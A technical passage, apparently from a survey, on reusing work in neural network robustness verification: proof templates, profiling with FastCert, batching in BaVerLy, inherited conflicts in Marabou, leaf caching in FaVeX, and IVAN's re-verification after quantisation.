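More templates increase the match rate, but not always by enough to make up for the time they add. On MNIST, with templates at layers 2 and 3, replacing one region for the whole image with four that each covered a quarter of it raised the match rate from 94.1% to 95.0%. The time rose from 1.11 to 3.49 seconds, longer than the 2.14 seconds without templates. But for rotations of up to 40 degrees in either direction, three templates were faster than one (8.3 seconds against 9.2, and 11.8 without any). The rotated images differed so much that templates around different angles matched different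 queries, and the match rate rose from 38% to 59%.

In another test, Fischer and colleagues combined rotations of up to 2 degrees with small changes in contrast and brightness. Cutting the ranges into more pieces raised the speedup from 1.6 to 2.9 times. Smaller pieces matched the template more often, and the verifier could reuse it for more of them. Even with a template, the finest division took 13.4 seconds per image, compared with 1.9 for the coarsest, but it verified 95% of the images instead of 73%.

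### Why templates fail on some networks

The networks in the patch experiments were favourable to templates because Fischer and colleagues had used provable bounds to train them specifically to resist patches. Das and colleagues tested a wider range of training methods and found that match rates vary greatly.

Their explanation is based on unstable neurons. An unstable neuron's range crosses zero, and so does any range that contains it, so every neuron that is unstable in a matching query is also unstable in the template. A template that covers many queries therefore includes all their unstable neurons.

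Suppose a layer has 200 neurons and each query makes ten of them unstable. If it is always the same ten, a template for all the queries needs only ten unstable neurons. But if 15 queries have no unstable neurons in common, the template needs at least 150. Every unstable neuron loosens the bounds on the following layers, so the verifier probably can't prove such a template, even though it can easily prove each query separately. Several smaller templates could cover the queries, but the verifier would have to make and compare all of them, and it would save nothing if each query needed its own template.

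To measure this, Das and colleagues define the *jointly stable neurons* of a layer for a threshold p as the share of its neurons that are stable in at least p percent of the queries. In the example with 15 different sets of ten, 50 neurons are stable in every query, so the share is 25% at p = 100. The share is 100% at p = 90, because each neuron is unstable in at most one of the 15 queries. A steep drop like this means the instability is spread over many neurons, and a template for all the queries would be very imprecise.

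They compared these values with match rates on 12 networks, six each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, all with seven layers of 200 neurons. For each network, they took 100 images and created 1,000 queries per image by letting between 1 and 30 random pixels vary. They also tested patches and geometric changes, with similar results. The training methods fall into three groups:

- **Standard training** aims only for correct labels.
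- **PGD** searches for inputs that fool the network and trains on them.
- **Certified training**, which includes the methods CPD, CURE, SABR and TAPS, uses provable bounds or approximations of them during training.

Networks with certified training generally had the highest match rates. Networks with standard or PGD training had lower rates, mainly in the early layers on MNIST and in all layers on CIFAR-10. Match rates also varied among the certified networks. At layer 2 on MNIST, about 80% of queries matched on the network trained with TAPS, but fewer than 60% on the one trained with CPD.

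Layers with more jointly stable neurons nearly always had more matches too. The exceptions were the early layers of the standard and PGD networks for CIFAR-10, where many neurons were jointly stable but few queries matched. A neuron can be active in every query and still have a very different range in each, and a single neuron outside the template's range prevents a match. Having few jointly stable neurons in a layer is therefore a good reason not to use templates there, but templates can also fail in layers that have many.

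### Choosing the layers by profiling

Earlier work chose the template layers by hand. Das and colleagues tested that approach, with one template each at layers 2 and 3, on few-pixel queries from Calzone and CoVerD. They tested all 48 combinations of 12 networks, two ways of generating queries and two incomplete verifiers (DeepZ and plain interval bounds), with 75,000 queries per image for ten images in each combination.

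The best speedup over using no templates was 1.91x, on a large MNIST network trained with CPD. But templates slowed the verifier down in 19 of the 48 combinations, by up to 14%. With 75,000 queries per image, the time for making templates hardly matters, so most of the loss came from comparing queries with templates they almost never matched.

FastCert, the tool that Das and colleagues propose, first tests whether templates are worth using. For each image, it does the following.

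1. For each layer where templates could save time, make one, two and four templates.
2. Pass 200 sample queries to that layer and count how many match.
3. Compute the lowest match rate at which templates would save time, which is (λm/r + ηm/(Lν)) × L/(L − k).
4. Keep the layer if the measured rate reaches this minimum, with the number of templates that works best there.
5. If no layer qualifies, verify all the queries without templates.

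For the MNIST network in the previous part, with λ = 20 and one template at layer 2, the minimum match rate is about 7%. In experiments by Das and colleagues, estimates of the match rate from fewer than about 150 samples varied a lot, but 200 samples were nearly always enough to tell whether a layer's rate was above or below the minimum.

Profiling can also find good layers when the fixed choice fails. On the MNIST network trained with PGD, DeepZ matched only 0.5% of the Calzone queries at layers 2 and 3, and templates made verification 9% slower. With the layers and numbers of templates that FastCert chose, 89% of the queries matched and the speedup was 1.17.

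On average, FastCert was 1.13 times faster than the template method with a fixed choice of layers. Compared with verification without templates, its average speedup over the 48 combinations was about 1.24 and its highest was 2.10, but in half of the combinations it was 1.08 or less. FastCert's main advantage is that it lets users try templates with little risk of slowing verification, because in the worst case it was only 4% slower than the verifier without them.

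### Using templates in an exact procedure

All these speedups are for incomplete verifiers. In the tests by Das and colleagues, DeepZ proved 43% to 98% of the queries, depending on the network, and interval bounds proved as few as 13%. Calzone and CoVerD would normally pass the hardest remaining queries to a complete solver, but Das and colleagues omitted this step to measure the effect of the templates alone.

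An exact procedure can use templates as a first pass:

1. Pass the query to layer k. If it matches a template, answer UNSAT.
2. Otherwise, continue to the output. If the bounds rule out the forbidden outputs, answer UNSAT.
3. If they don't, send the query to a complete verifier and use its answer.

This keeps the procedure complete, because the first two steps return only proved answers and the complete verifier decides everything else. For the few-pixel families, Calzone adds a step before the complete verifier. If the incomplete verifier can't prove a large set of pixels, Calzone divides the set into smaller ones and tries again. Only sets of the original size (three pixels, for example) that remain unproved go to the complete verifier.

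The time that templates save then depends on how much of the total the first pass takes. On the seven-layer MNIST network, DeepZ proved 97% of the patch queries, leaving an average of 22 out of 729 per image. If the complete verifier needed ten seconds for each remaining query, the total would be 222 seconds without templates and 221 with them. But for 81% of the images, the first pass proved all 729 queries, so templates would cut the time to an exact answer by about half. Templates are therefore useful in an exact procedure if the incomplete verifier proves nearly all the queries, but hardly matter if branch and bound takes most of the time.

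A complete verifier could also help make the templates. Fischer and colleagues note that a more precise verifier could prove templates that DeepZ can't. Matching against those templates could then prove queries that would otherwise go to the complete verifier. Fischer and colleagues did not test this. Proving one box at an inner layer may also be hard, because a box for 200 neurons has 200 dimensions.

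For few-pixel attacks, tighter bounds can reduce the number of queries instead. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) derives the smallest convex set that contains all images with at most a given number of changed pixels. This set limits the total change as well as each pixel. In the four-pixel example, the total change can't exceed 0.5, so y = 2x₁ + 2x₃ + 2 is at least 3. This proves all four patch queries in one step, without a template.

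### Joining regions in a complete verifier

A complete verifier can also share work between regions directly, without keeping templates for later. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) does this with BaVerLy, which builds on MIPVerify's mixed-integer programs to check whether small changes to any of a set of images can alter their labels.

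1. Choose a small group of images with the same label, usually no more than four or eight, for which mostly the same neurons are active.
2. Compute bounds for each image's region separately, up to an inner layer.
3. From that layer on, solve a single program for the whole group. It looks for a point that lies within the bounds of any one of the images and leads to a wrong label.
4. If there is no such point, all the images in the group are robust.
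5. If there is one, check the image it belongs to separately, from the input onward. Then remove that image from the group and continue with the others.

The separate check in step 5 is necessary because the bounds may contain points that no input produces. This check makes the method complete and reuses the bounds from step 2.

For each image in the group, BaVerLy adds a variable to the program in step 3 that is either 0 or 1, and exactly one of these variables must be 1. The variable that equals 1 selects which image's bounds apply and identifies the image to check in step 5. With one large box for the whole group, a neuron that lies between 0 and 1 for one image and between 5 and 6 for another could also take the value 3, which neither image can produce. When Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen joined the images in a single box at the input instead, they could prove at most two of them robust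 within ten hours. BaVerLy decided all 98 correctly classified images in the same set in 1.4 hours.

Choosing images that activate the same neurons keeps the combined program small, because a neuron that is active for one image and inactive for another is unstable for the group. The best group size therefore depends on the images. BaVerLy learns the best one during the run from how many images per minute it has proved with each size. In three tests on sets of 980 images, this was between 1.5 and 4.5 times faster than choosing sizes at random.

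On sets of 100 images with the same label, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times faster than MIPVerify, which checked the images one by one using the same number of threads. The speedups ranged from 1.4 to 4.1. In the best case, the total time fell from 23.6 to 5.8 hours. With 100 images spread over all ten labels, the groups were less similar and the speedups were between 1.4 and 2.6.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also tested the earlier template method and report a speedup of at most 1.21. This speedup and BaVerLy's have different baselines, because templates speed up a fast incomplete verifier and BaVerLy speeds up a slow complete one. The number of images proved robust is a more informative comparison. On one network, DeepZ proved 56 of 88 correctly classified images robust, while BaVerLy proved 69.

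BaVerLy's results show that sharing work can speed up exact verification, but not that it is the fastest option. The only complete verifier in the comparison was MIPVerify, which took about one to 20 minutes per image on these small networks. For anyone with a GPU, α,β-CROWN is worth trying first on a few of the images, since it may verify them individually faster than BaVerLy does in groups.

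## Reusing learned conflicts between queries on one network

A template lets an incomplete verifier skip the later layers of a network. A complete verifier can instead reuse conflicts, which are combinations of neuron phases that its search has shown cannot occur in a violating input. If the next query is about the same network and a region inside the first one, those combinations are still impossible, so the verifier doesn't have to rule them out again.

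### Tasks that produce chains of queries

Three common tasks make a verifier answer many similar queries about one network:

- **Finding the largest safe radius.** The user wants the largest ε for which changing each pixel by up to ε cannot alter the label. A binary search tries one radius after another, going up after an UNSAT answer and down after a SAT answer.
- **Recursive input splitting.** When a verifier runs out of time on a region, it cuts the region in two and tries each half, as in Split-and-Conquer.
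- **Explaining a prediction.** The aim is to find a set of input features, such as pixels, that fixes the label on its own. As long as these features keep their values, no change to the others can alter the label. The set is *minimal* if this stops being true when any one feature is removed. As *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes, finding a minimal set takes many queries.

Verifiers normally start each of these queries from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, by Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), describes a version of Marabou that reuses conflicts learned in earlier queries.

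### Conflicts and refinements

A *conflict clause* records a combination of neuron phases that cannot occur together in a violating input. For example, if the subproblem with neuron 1 active and neuron 4 inactive is UNSAT, then any violating input must have neuron 1 inactive or neuron 4 active.

A query is a *refinement* of an earlier one if both concern the same network and the new input region and forbidden outputs lie within the old ones. Every conflict of the earlier query also holds for the refinement. Any input that violates the refinement also violates the earlier query, because it lies in the earlier region and its output is among the earlier forbidden outputs. Its phases are the same in both queries because the network is the same. A combination of phases that the verifier ruled out for the earlier query therefore cannot occur in a violating input of the refinement.

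The earlier query doesn't have to be finished. A conflict that the verifier recorded before it ran out of time is just as valid.

Conflicts learned on a smaller input range may not hold on a larger one. The small network from the first section, with a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) and y = −a − b, is an example. Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and outputs of −3 or less are forbidden. Interval bounds only give y ≥ −4, so the verifier splits on neuron a. Each part has y ≥ −2 and is UNSAT, which yields two conflicts, "a is active" and "a is inactive". Now let the inputs range from −2 to 2. The input (2, 2) makes a active and gives y = −4, so the first conflict no longer holds. A verifier that kept both conflicts would have no phase left for neuron a and would wrongly answer UNSAT.

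The two conflicts hold for every region inside the smaller square, but are of no use there because a refinement of an UNSAT query is also UNSAT and needs no search. Inherited conflicts can save time only if the earlier query was SAT or timed out.

### Which queries can inherit

In a search for the safe radius, a query can inherit conflicts only from queries with a larger radius. The next table shows an invented search that starts between 0, which is safe, and 0.16, which is not. It follows the procedure of Elsaleh and colleagues, which tries the midpoint of the remaining interval and, if that query times out, a point a quarter of the way up.

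| Query | Radius | Answer | Inherits from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | SAT | none |
| 2 | 0.04 | UNSAT | 1 |
| 3 | 0.06 | timeout | 1 |
| 4 | 0.05 | UNSAT | 1 and 3 |
| 5 | 0.065 | SAT | 1 |
| 6 | 0.0575 | UNSAT | 1, 3 and 5 |

No later query reuses conflicts from queries 2 and 4, because every radius tried after an UNSAT answer is larger. This limits the method, since only UNSAT queries require the verifier to search the whole tree. All reused conflicts come from runs that timed out or found a counterexample, and a run that finds a counterexample quickly produces few conflicts.

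Input splitting suits the method better. Each half lies inside the region that timed out, so it inherits the conflicts of that region and of all the larger regions it came from. The two halves can't use each other's conflicts, because neither contains the other. They are therefore easy to run on different workers, each of which needs only a copy of the inherited conflicts.

The search for a minimal feature set starts with every feature fixed and tries to free groups of features. If a group fails, the verifier tries part of it, so the new query is a refinement of the failed one. If a group succeeds, its features stay free and the verifier adds others, so the new region extends beyond the one just proved safe.

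For feature sets, keeping counterexamples also helps. Suppose freeing a group of features gave SAT, but the verifier then proves that the first half of the group can stay free. The next query in the published procedure frees the second half as well, so it covers the same region that already gave SAT, and the old counterexample would answer it immediately.

### How the verifier uses inherited conflicts

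Elsaleh and colleagues combine Marabou with CaDiCaL, the Boolean solver that PICID also uses. For each query, the verifier does the following.

1. Load the conflicts of all earlier queries that the new one refines into a fresh Boolean solver.
2. At each node of the search tree, compute bounds as usual.
3. If the bounds show that the node is UNSAT, record its conflict and drop the node. Skip the recording if the store already has a conflict that involves only some of the same phases.
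4. If the bounds don't decide the node, pass all the phases fixed so far to the Boolean solver.
5. If these phases contradict the stored conflicts, drop the node.
6. Otherwise, fix any further phases that the conflicts force, then split and continue.

Suppose the verifier has inherited three conflicts:

- neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive
- neuron 1 active, neuron 2 active, neuron 3 active
- neuron 2 active, neuron 3 inactive

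At a node where neuron 1 is active, the first conflict forces neuron 2 to be active. The second then forces neuron 3 to be inactive, which the third rules out. The node is therefore UNSAT, although no single conflict is enough to show it. With only the first two conflicts, the verifier would fix neurons 2 and 3 and avoid two splits.

The Boolean solver can also combine the conflicts from a whole branch of an earlier search. If the earlier run finished every leaf below a node, the new run can drop that node as soon as it reaches it, even if each conflict describes only one leaf. This requires the new search to fix the same phases, which may never happen if it starts by splitting on other neurons.

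### Three experiments

In all three experiments, the baseline solved the same queries without inheriting conflicts. The last column counts how often the conflicts ruled out a node or fixed a phase.

| Task | Average solving time | Solved | Conflicts recorded per task | Uses per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe radius, 1,000 digit images | 315.6 s, then 233.5 s with reuse | 160, then 185 | 107.4 | 8.2 |
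| Input splitting, 491 queries | 84.1 s, then 43.9 s with reuse | 489, then 491 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Feature sets, 70 traffic signs | fixed time budget | | 92.1 | 2.3 |

The radius search used an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and determined each radius to within 0.001. Reusing conflicts gave a speedup of 1.35. However, more than 800 of the 1,000 searches did not finish with either method, and Elsaleh and colleagues do not explain whether or how the average times include them. Reuse also increased the number of finished searches by 16%, which is easier to interpret.

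The input-splitting queries came from training a *Lyapunov certificate*, a second network meant to prove that a learned controller brings a spacecraft to its docking position without entering unsafe states. Training alternates between improving the certificate and using a verifier to search for inputs on which the certificate fails. The first attempt at each query had a time limit of 5 seconds, each further split raised that limit by half, and the total limit per query was 1,200 seconds.

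Here the speedup was 1.92. The experiment left out 189 of the training run's 680 queries because they needed no splitting and so could not benefit. Including them would lower the speedup only to about 1.88, because each took at most 5 seconds. The baseline's two timeouts, counted at 1,200 seconds each, account for at most 5 of the 40 seconds saved per query.

For the traffic signs, the program ran for a fixed time and returned the smallest sufficient set it had found. The sets had 844 features on average with reuse and 849 without. During the first 20 seconds or so, runs with reuse were sometimes slightly behind because recording conflicts takes time. After that, they tended to reach smaller sets sooner. These results cover only 70 of 1,000 images, since the other 930 produced no conflicts that a later query could reuse.

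### Large savings from few uses

The time saved is surprisingly large for so few uses of learned conflicts. If the averages cover the same tasks, each use saved about 10 seconds in the radius search and 24 seconds in input splitting. That is four to five times the average time the solver took per recorded conflict, which is plausible if a typical use ruled out a small branch with several leaves.

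With input splitting, a small time saving can also lead to a larger one. An attempt that needs 5.2 seconds fails under a 5-second limit and leads to two more attempts. If an inherited conflict saves half a second, the first attempt succeeds and the verifier avoids the other two.

Some of the speedup may have other causes. The new version of Marabou can keep the encoded network in memory between queries instead of rebuilding it, and the paper does not state whether the baseline did this too. Fixing a phase also changes the order of the search, which can shorten or lengthen a SAT query by chance. Elsaleh and colleagues describe the 1.7 uses in input splitting as an average per task in one place and per attempt in another. A task can involve many attempts, so if the second description is right, each use saved much less than 24 seconds.

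A run that records conflicts but never inherits them would separate these effects, so it is the right baseline for evaluating conflict reuse in a verifier.

Most conflicts also seem never to be used. There were 13 recorded conflicts for every use in the radius search and 40 for the traffic signs. One likely reason is that the conflicts are too long.

### Why shorter conflicts prune more

A conflict involving k neurons rules out one in 2ᵏ of all phase combinations, which is about 0.1% for ten neurons and 25% for two. Each neuron the verifier can remove from a conflict doubles this share. Elsaleh and colleagues do not try to shorten their conflicts, so the conflicts may contain splits that did not contribute to the contradiction.

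To see the difference, add a third neuron c = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) to the small network, so that y = −a − b + c. Both inputs again lie between −2 and 2, and outputs of −5 or less are forbidden. Suppose the verifier splits on c first, and then on a in the part where c is active. Both resulting subproblems have y ≥ −4, so they are UNSAT.

If the verifier records every split on the path, the two conflicts are "c active, a active" and "c active, a inactive". Together they show only that c is inactive in any violating input, so the verifier still has to search the case where c is inactive. But both proofs use only c ≥ 0, which is true in either phase of c, so the verifier can shorten the conflicts to "a active" and "a inactive". Together these rule out every violating input, which settles the query.

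PICID finds such short conflicts from its proofs. When a subproblem is UNSAT, the solver has a list of multipliers that make the linear constraints add up to a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. The proof does not need bounds that drop out of this sum. PICID traces each remaining bound back to the original query or to the split that produced it, and puts only those splits into the conflict. If the solver derived a bound from other bounds, PICID traces the proof of that bound in the same way.

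The tracing takes little time because the proof already exists. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) used an earlier version of this analysis to remove unnecessary steps from Marabou's proofs. It made the proofs 37% to 82% smaller and verification 7% to 20% slower. Without splitting queries across cores, PICID was on average between 2.3 and 5 times faster than proof-producing Marabou on UNSAT queries, and between 1.5 times slower and 2.9 times faster on SAT queries. Not all of this difference comes from shorter conflicts, since PICID also gave the Boolean solver a much larger role in the search.

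Within a single query, long conflicts are nearly useless. Zhou and colleagues point out that a conflict containing the full path to a subproblem excludes no other subproblem in the tree, because each one already differs from that path in at least one phase. Their extension of α,β-CROWN removes the splits that improved the bound least and recomputes the bound. If the subproblem is still UNSAT, it keeps the shorter conflict and tries to remove more splits. It also explores the nodes nearest the root first, because their paths are shorter. On two benchmarks of large image classifiers, this raised the number of properties proved from 119 to 125 and from 135 to 140.

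A verifier can also look for short conflicts directly. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026), the verifier fixes each unstable neuron in each phase before the search starts and computes quick bounds. If a phase is impossible, the verifier has found a conflict with one neuron. If a phase forces another neuron to be active or inactive, it has found a conflict with two. The verifier also uses these conflicts to shorten longer ones. For example, if neuron 1 being active forces neuron 2 to be active, then the conflict "1 active, 2 active, 3 inactive" doesn't need neuron 2. Davis and Wu added this method to Marabou and α,β-CROWN, which then proved up to 34% more queries UNSAT.

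All these methods shorten conflicts within one query, and no published experiment appears to have reused the shortened conflicts in the next query. The proof above applies to shortened conflicts because it doesn't depend on how the verifier found them. With the quick tests of Davis and Wu, reusing conflicts would also avoid recomputing the same bounds, which takes two passes per unstable neuron.

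A label such as "neuron 2" would have to refer to the same neuron in every query, as it does in PICID's combined proofs. Conflicts would also need to be checked before reuse, because rounding errors become more serious when one wrong conflict could affect every later query that inherits it. PICID produces a proof for each conflict, which a user could have checked before passing the conflict on.

### Starting from the leaves of the last search

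Conflicts don't help when the region grows from one query to the next, as it usually does in another procedure for explaining predictions. This procedure tests the features one at a time. If freeing a feature cannot change the label, the feature stays free and the next query frees another as well, so the new region contains the old one. If the feature has to stay fixed, the next query frees a different feature instead, and neither region contains the other.

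De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, therefore reuse only the splits. Their program, FaVeX, stores the phases fixed at each leaf of the last search tree and starts the next query from those leaves. In one of their examples, the verifier splits on neuron 13 and then, where neuron 13 is inactive, on neuron 11. This gives three leaves:

- neuron 13 active
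- neuron 13 inactive, neuron 11 active
- neuron 13 inactive, neuron 11 inactive

The next query starts with these three subproblems and splits them further if necessary. The idea is a simpler form of the specification tree, which was designed for networks that change.

Starting from the leaves is correct for any input region because together they cover every combination of phases. A run that stops early must also save its open subproblems, including the one in progress, or the leaves will miss some combinations. The published pseudocode omits the subproblem in progress when time runs out, but this causes no error in the program, which never starts from the leaves of a run that timed out.

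If the new query needs the same tree as the old one, this method can save at most about half of the work. A tree with n leaves has n − 1 inner nodes, so the verifier computes bounds for n nodes instead of 2n − 1. The measured speedups are just below this limit. On classifiers with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, caching the leaves reduced the average time per explanation from 477 to 275 seconds for traffic signs (a speedup of 1.7) and from 198 to 111 seconds for CIFAR-10 (a speedup of 1.8).

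On convolutional networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 neurons, caching changed the time by less than 1.5% in either direction. De Palma and colleagues suggest that with so many neurons to choose from, a split that helps one query is unlikely to help the next.

Old leaves can also slow the verifier down. If the new query needs only three subproblems and the verifier starts with 500, most of the work is unnecessary. FaVeX therefore discards the leaves when their number exceeds a set limit. For digit images on the smaller convolutional network, it took 613 seconds per explanation with a limit of 25 leaves and 786 seconds with no limit. On the small traffic-sign network, raising the limit from 25 to 500 reduced the time from 41 to 29 seconds.

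FaVeX saved more time by reusing failed searches for a counterexample. It keeps the input that came closest to changing the label and, for the next query, varies only the newly freed features of that input. Adding this step to leaf caching reduced the time from 275 to 55 seconds on one small network and from 111 to 25 seconds on the other. The only condition on the regions is the usual check that the counterexample lies in the new one.

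The next table compares the two ways of reusing a search tree.

| | Inherited conflicts | Cached leaves |
|---|---|---|
| What the program stores | Phase combinations that it has ruled out | The phases fixed at each leaf |
| What stays true | No violating input has such a combination | The leaves cover the whole query |
| Which new queries can use it | Only refinements | Any query on the same network |
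| Work for each stored item | A check by the Boolean solver | New bounds |
| When it loses time | Recording and checking conflicts that are never used | The new query needs fewer or different splits |

When the region shrinks after a timeout, a verifier could combine the two ideas. Leaves already proved UNSAT remain UNSAT in the smaller region, so the verifier could start from the open leaves alone and avoid recomputing bounds for the inner nodes and finished leaves. Neither Elsaleh and colleagues nor De Palma and colleagues tested this, but it would be a natural next step for recursive input splitting, where every new query follows a timeout on a larger region.

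## Re-verifying a network after quantisation or fine-tuning

Templates, inherited conflicts and cached leaves save work on a network that stays the same, but teams often change a network's weights after verifying it and before using it. *Quantisation* rounds the weights to fewer bits, which saves memory and time. *Weight pruning* sets some weights to zero, and *fine-tuning* trains the network a little more on new data. The old proof does not cover the new network, because the verifier computed every bound from the old weights. If an output was close to the forbidden ones, a tiny change to the weights could create a violating input.

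According to Ugare and colleagues, developers still judge a network mainly by its accuracy on test data because verifying each new version from scratch takes too long. Their tool IVAN records the splits made while verifying the original network in a specification tree, then uses that tree to guide verification of the new version. Both networks must have the same layers and the same number of neurons, because a split such as "neuron 13 is active" must refer to a neuron that exists in both.

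### What survives a change of weights

In the small network from the first section, a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) and y = −a − b. Both inputs lie between −2 and 2, and the property is y > −5. The verifier proved it by splitting on neuron a, which gave two leaves. Suppose an update changes only neuron a, which becomes ReLU(0.9x₁ + 1.1x₂).

At the input (−2, 1.8), neuron a used to be inactive because its input was −0.2. Now its input is 0.18, so it is active, and this point has moved from one leaf to the other. But it still lies in one of them. Whatever the weights are, the input of a neuron is either negative or not, so the two leaves still cover the whole region. The new query is UNSAT if the verifier can prove both leaves again with the new weights:

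- If a is active, it is at most 4. The constraint 0.9x₁ + 1.1x₂ ≥ 0 keeps b below 0.37, so y is above −4.4.
- If a is inactive, it is zero. Since b is at most 4, y is at least −4.

This takes two *bounding calls*, each of which computes bounds for one subproblem. A search from scratch would need three, because interval bounds for the whole region still give only y ≥ −8.

Ugare and colleagues prove by induction that the leaves of a split tree together cover the whole query. A tree with only a root covers the query, and each split replaces a leaf with two parts that together cover that leaf. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights. It is even simpler for input splitting, because halving an input range doesn't involve the network.

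Learned conflicts lack this advantage. In the old network, a and b could both be active only where x₁ + x₂ = 0, and y is 0 there, so a verifier could have recorded that no violating input has both active. In the new network, both are active at (−2, 1.8). That point is safe, but the old proof of the recorded conflict no longer holds.

### Reuse, reorder and prune

IVAN treats a property as a score that must not be negative, such as the correct label's output minus another label's. The old run computed a lower bound LB(n) on this score at every node n and proved the node if LB(n) was at least zero. IVAN stores these bounds along with the splits and uses them in three steps.

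**Reuse** starts the new search from the leaves of the old search tree. If the verifier can't prove a leaf with the new weights, it splits that leaf as usual.

**Reorder** changes the branching rule so that splits that helped before come first. IVAN measures how much a split on neuron r at node n helped by its *improvement*:

I(n, r) = min(LB(n₁) − LB(n), LB(n₂) − LB(n)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the two parts. Suppose a node has the bound −7. A split into parts with bounds −6.5 and −1 has an improvement of only 0.5, while a split into parts with −4 and −3 has an improvement of 3. The smaller of the two gains counts because the verifier has to prove both parts.

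Averaging the improvement over all nodes where the old search split on r gives the observed score H_obs(r). IVAN then combines it with H(n, r), the score that the ordinary branching rule gives the neuron:

H_new(n, r) = α · H(n, r) + (1 − α) · (H_obs(r) − θ).

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, and θ is the improvement threshold that separates good splits from bad ones. With α = 0.25 and θ = 0.01, a neuron with an ordinary score of 0.4 and an observed score of 0.11 gets 0.1 + 0.075 = 0.175. A neuron with an ordinary score of 0.5 and an observed score of 0 gets 0.125 − 0.0075, or about 0.118, so it now ranks below the first. The formula does not give an observed score for a neuron that the old search never split.

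The first two steps conflict because a search that starts from the old leaves keeps all the old splits, including the bad ones, so a better order can affect only later splits. **Pruning** the tree solves this by removing every split whose improvement is θ or less. The search then starts from the leaves of the remaining tree.

Removing a split leaves two subtrees where there is room for one. IVAN keeps the subtree of the part whose bound was closer to the parent's. In the example above, the part with the bound −6.5 was almost the same problem as its parent with −7, so the splits that worked below it will probably suit the parent too. IVAN discards everything below the other part. (The published pseudocode makes the kept part's first split without testing it, so if two bad splits follow each other, only the first disappears.)

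The smaller tree still covers the query because every remaining split has both phases. But its leaves no longer fix the phase of the removed neuron, so they are larger subproblems than before. Some may need further splits, even if the weights have hardly changed.

### From nine bounding calls to three

Ugare and colleagues illustrate the steps with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and four ReLUs, where the property to prove is that the output is at least −14. On the old network, the bound on the score at the root is −7, and the verifier needs four splits to prove the property, starting with neuron 1. This gives a tree of nine nodes, five of them leaves. Verifying the new network from scratch would build the same tree and so take nine bounding calls.

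A formula gives the number of calls for any starting tree:

calls = final nodes + (1 − initial nodes)/2.

The formula follows from counting leaves. If every split makes two parts, a tree with m nodes has (m + 1)/2 leaves. The verifier bounds each leaf of the initial tree, then every node it adds. With m initial nodes and f final ones, it makes (m + 1)/2 + f − m calls, which simplifies to the formula.

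| Method | Initial nodes | Final nodes | Bounding calls | New splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 1 | 9 | 9 + 0 = 9 | 4 |
| Reuse | 9 | 9 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 0 |
| Reorder | 1 | 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 2 |
| IVAN (all three steps) | 5 | 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 |

Reuse and reorder both need five calls. Reuse skips the four inner nodes of the old tree. Reorder starts again at the root but builds a smaller tree because it puts neuron 4 first and neuron 1 last in the splitting order. Pruning removes the split on neuron 1 and the smaller of the two subtrees below it. Five nodes remain, and the verifier can prove all three leaves immediately.

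The example is favourable because none of the three leaves needs another split. If one did, the final tree would have seven nodes and the search would take 7 − 2 = 5 calls.

If verifying the new network requires exactly the old tree, reuse alone gives less than a twofold speedup, the same limit as for cached leaves. Larger speedups require a smaller tree.

### A guarantee for small changes to the last layer

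How much can the weights change before the old leaves stop being enough? Ugare and colleagues answer this for changes to the weights of the last layer. Let E be the matrix of those changes. The old tree proves the property for the new network exactly if it did so for the old one, provided that

‖E‖ ≤ m/(‖C‖ · η).

- ‖E‖ is the size of the change, the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes.
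- m is the margin of the old result. If the old tree proved the property, m is the smallest lower bound on the score over its leaves.
- C is the list of coefficients that turns the outputs into the score, and ‖C‖ is its length. If the score is one output minus another, ‖C‖ = √2.
- η is the greatest length that the vector of values entering the last layer can have, according to the verifier's bounds.

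Changing the weights by E shifts the outputs by at most ‖E‖ · η, and therefore the score by at most ‖C‖ · ‖E‖ · η. If this is no more than the margin, a positive bound can't become negative.

For example, if the margin is 0.5, the score compares two outputs, and η = 10, the limit on ‖E‖ is 0.5/(1.41 × 10), or about 0.035. A last layer that connects 256 neurons to ten outputs has 2,560 weights, so each weight could change by about 0.0007.

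Rounding to eight bits typically exceeds this limit. If the weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, 256 evenly spaced values are about 0.004 apart. The typical rounding error is about 0.0011 per weight, which gives ‖E‖ ≈ 0.057 for the layer. With 16 bits, the errors are about 256 times smaller, so ‖E‖ is far below the limit.

But the theorem does not cover ordinary quantisation, even to 16 bits, because quantisation rounds the weights of every layer. Rounding the earlier layers changes the inputs to the last layer, and the proof requires those inputs and the last layer's biases to stay the same. The theorem does cover fine-tuning of only the last layer's weights, provided the change is small enough.

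The guarantee covers reuse but does not cover the pruned tree. If changes stay within a similar but stricter limit, another theorem gives the speedup from reuse as the number of nodes in the old tree divided by the number of leaves, which is again just under 2. IVAN's larger gains have no such guarantee, and Ugare and colleagues leave an analysis of the full method to future work.

### Measured speedups

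The main experiment covered five image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons. For each, Ugare and colleagues took 56 to 100 robustness queries, verified them on the original network, rounded the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers (int16 and int8), and verified the queries again. The baseline was the same verifier starting from scratch on the rounded network. The verifier ran on a 64-core CPU and solved a linear program for each bounding call.

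The table gives the baseline's total time divided by the method's total time, over all queries that the baseline solved. The last column counts queries that IVAN solved and the baseline did not.

| Network | Rounding | Reuse | Reorder | IVAN | Extra solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | int16 | 2.51 | 2.71 | 4.43 | 0 |
| | int8 | 1.07 | 1.64 | 2.02 | 0 |
| MNIST, convolutional | int16 | 1.62 | 2.15 | 3.09 | 2 |
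| | int8 | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.71 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | int16 | 1.02 | 1.57 | 2.52 | 2 |
| | int8 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.78 | 0 |
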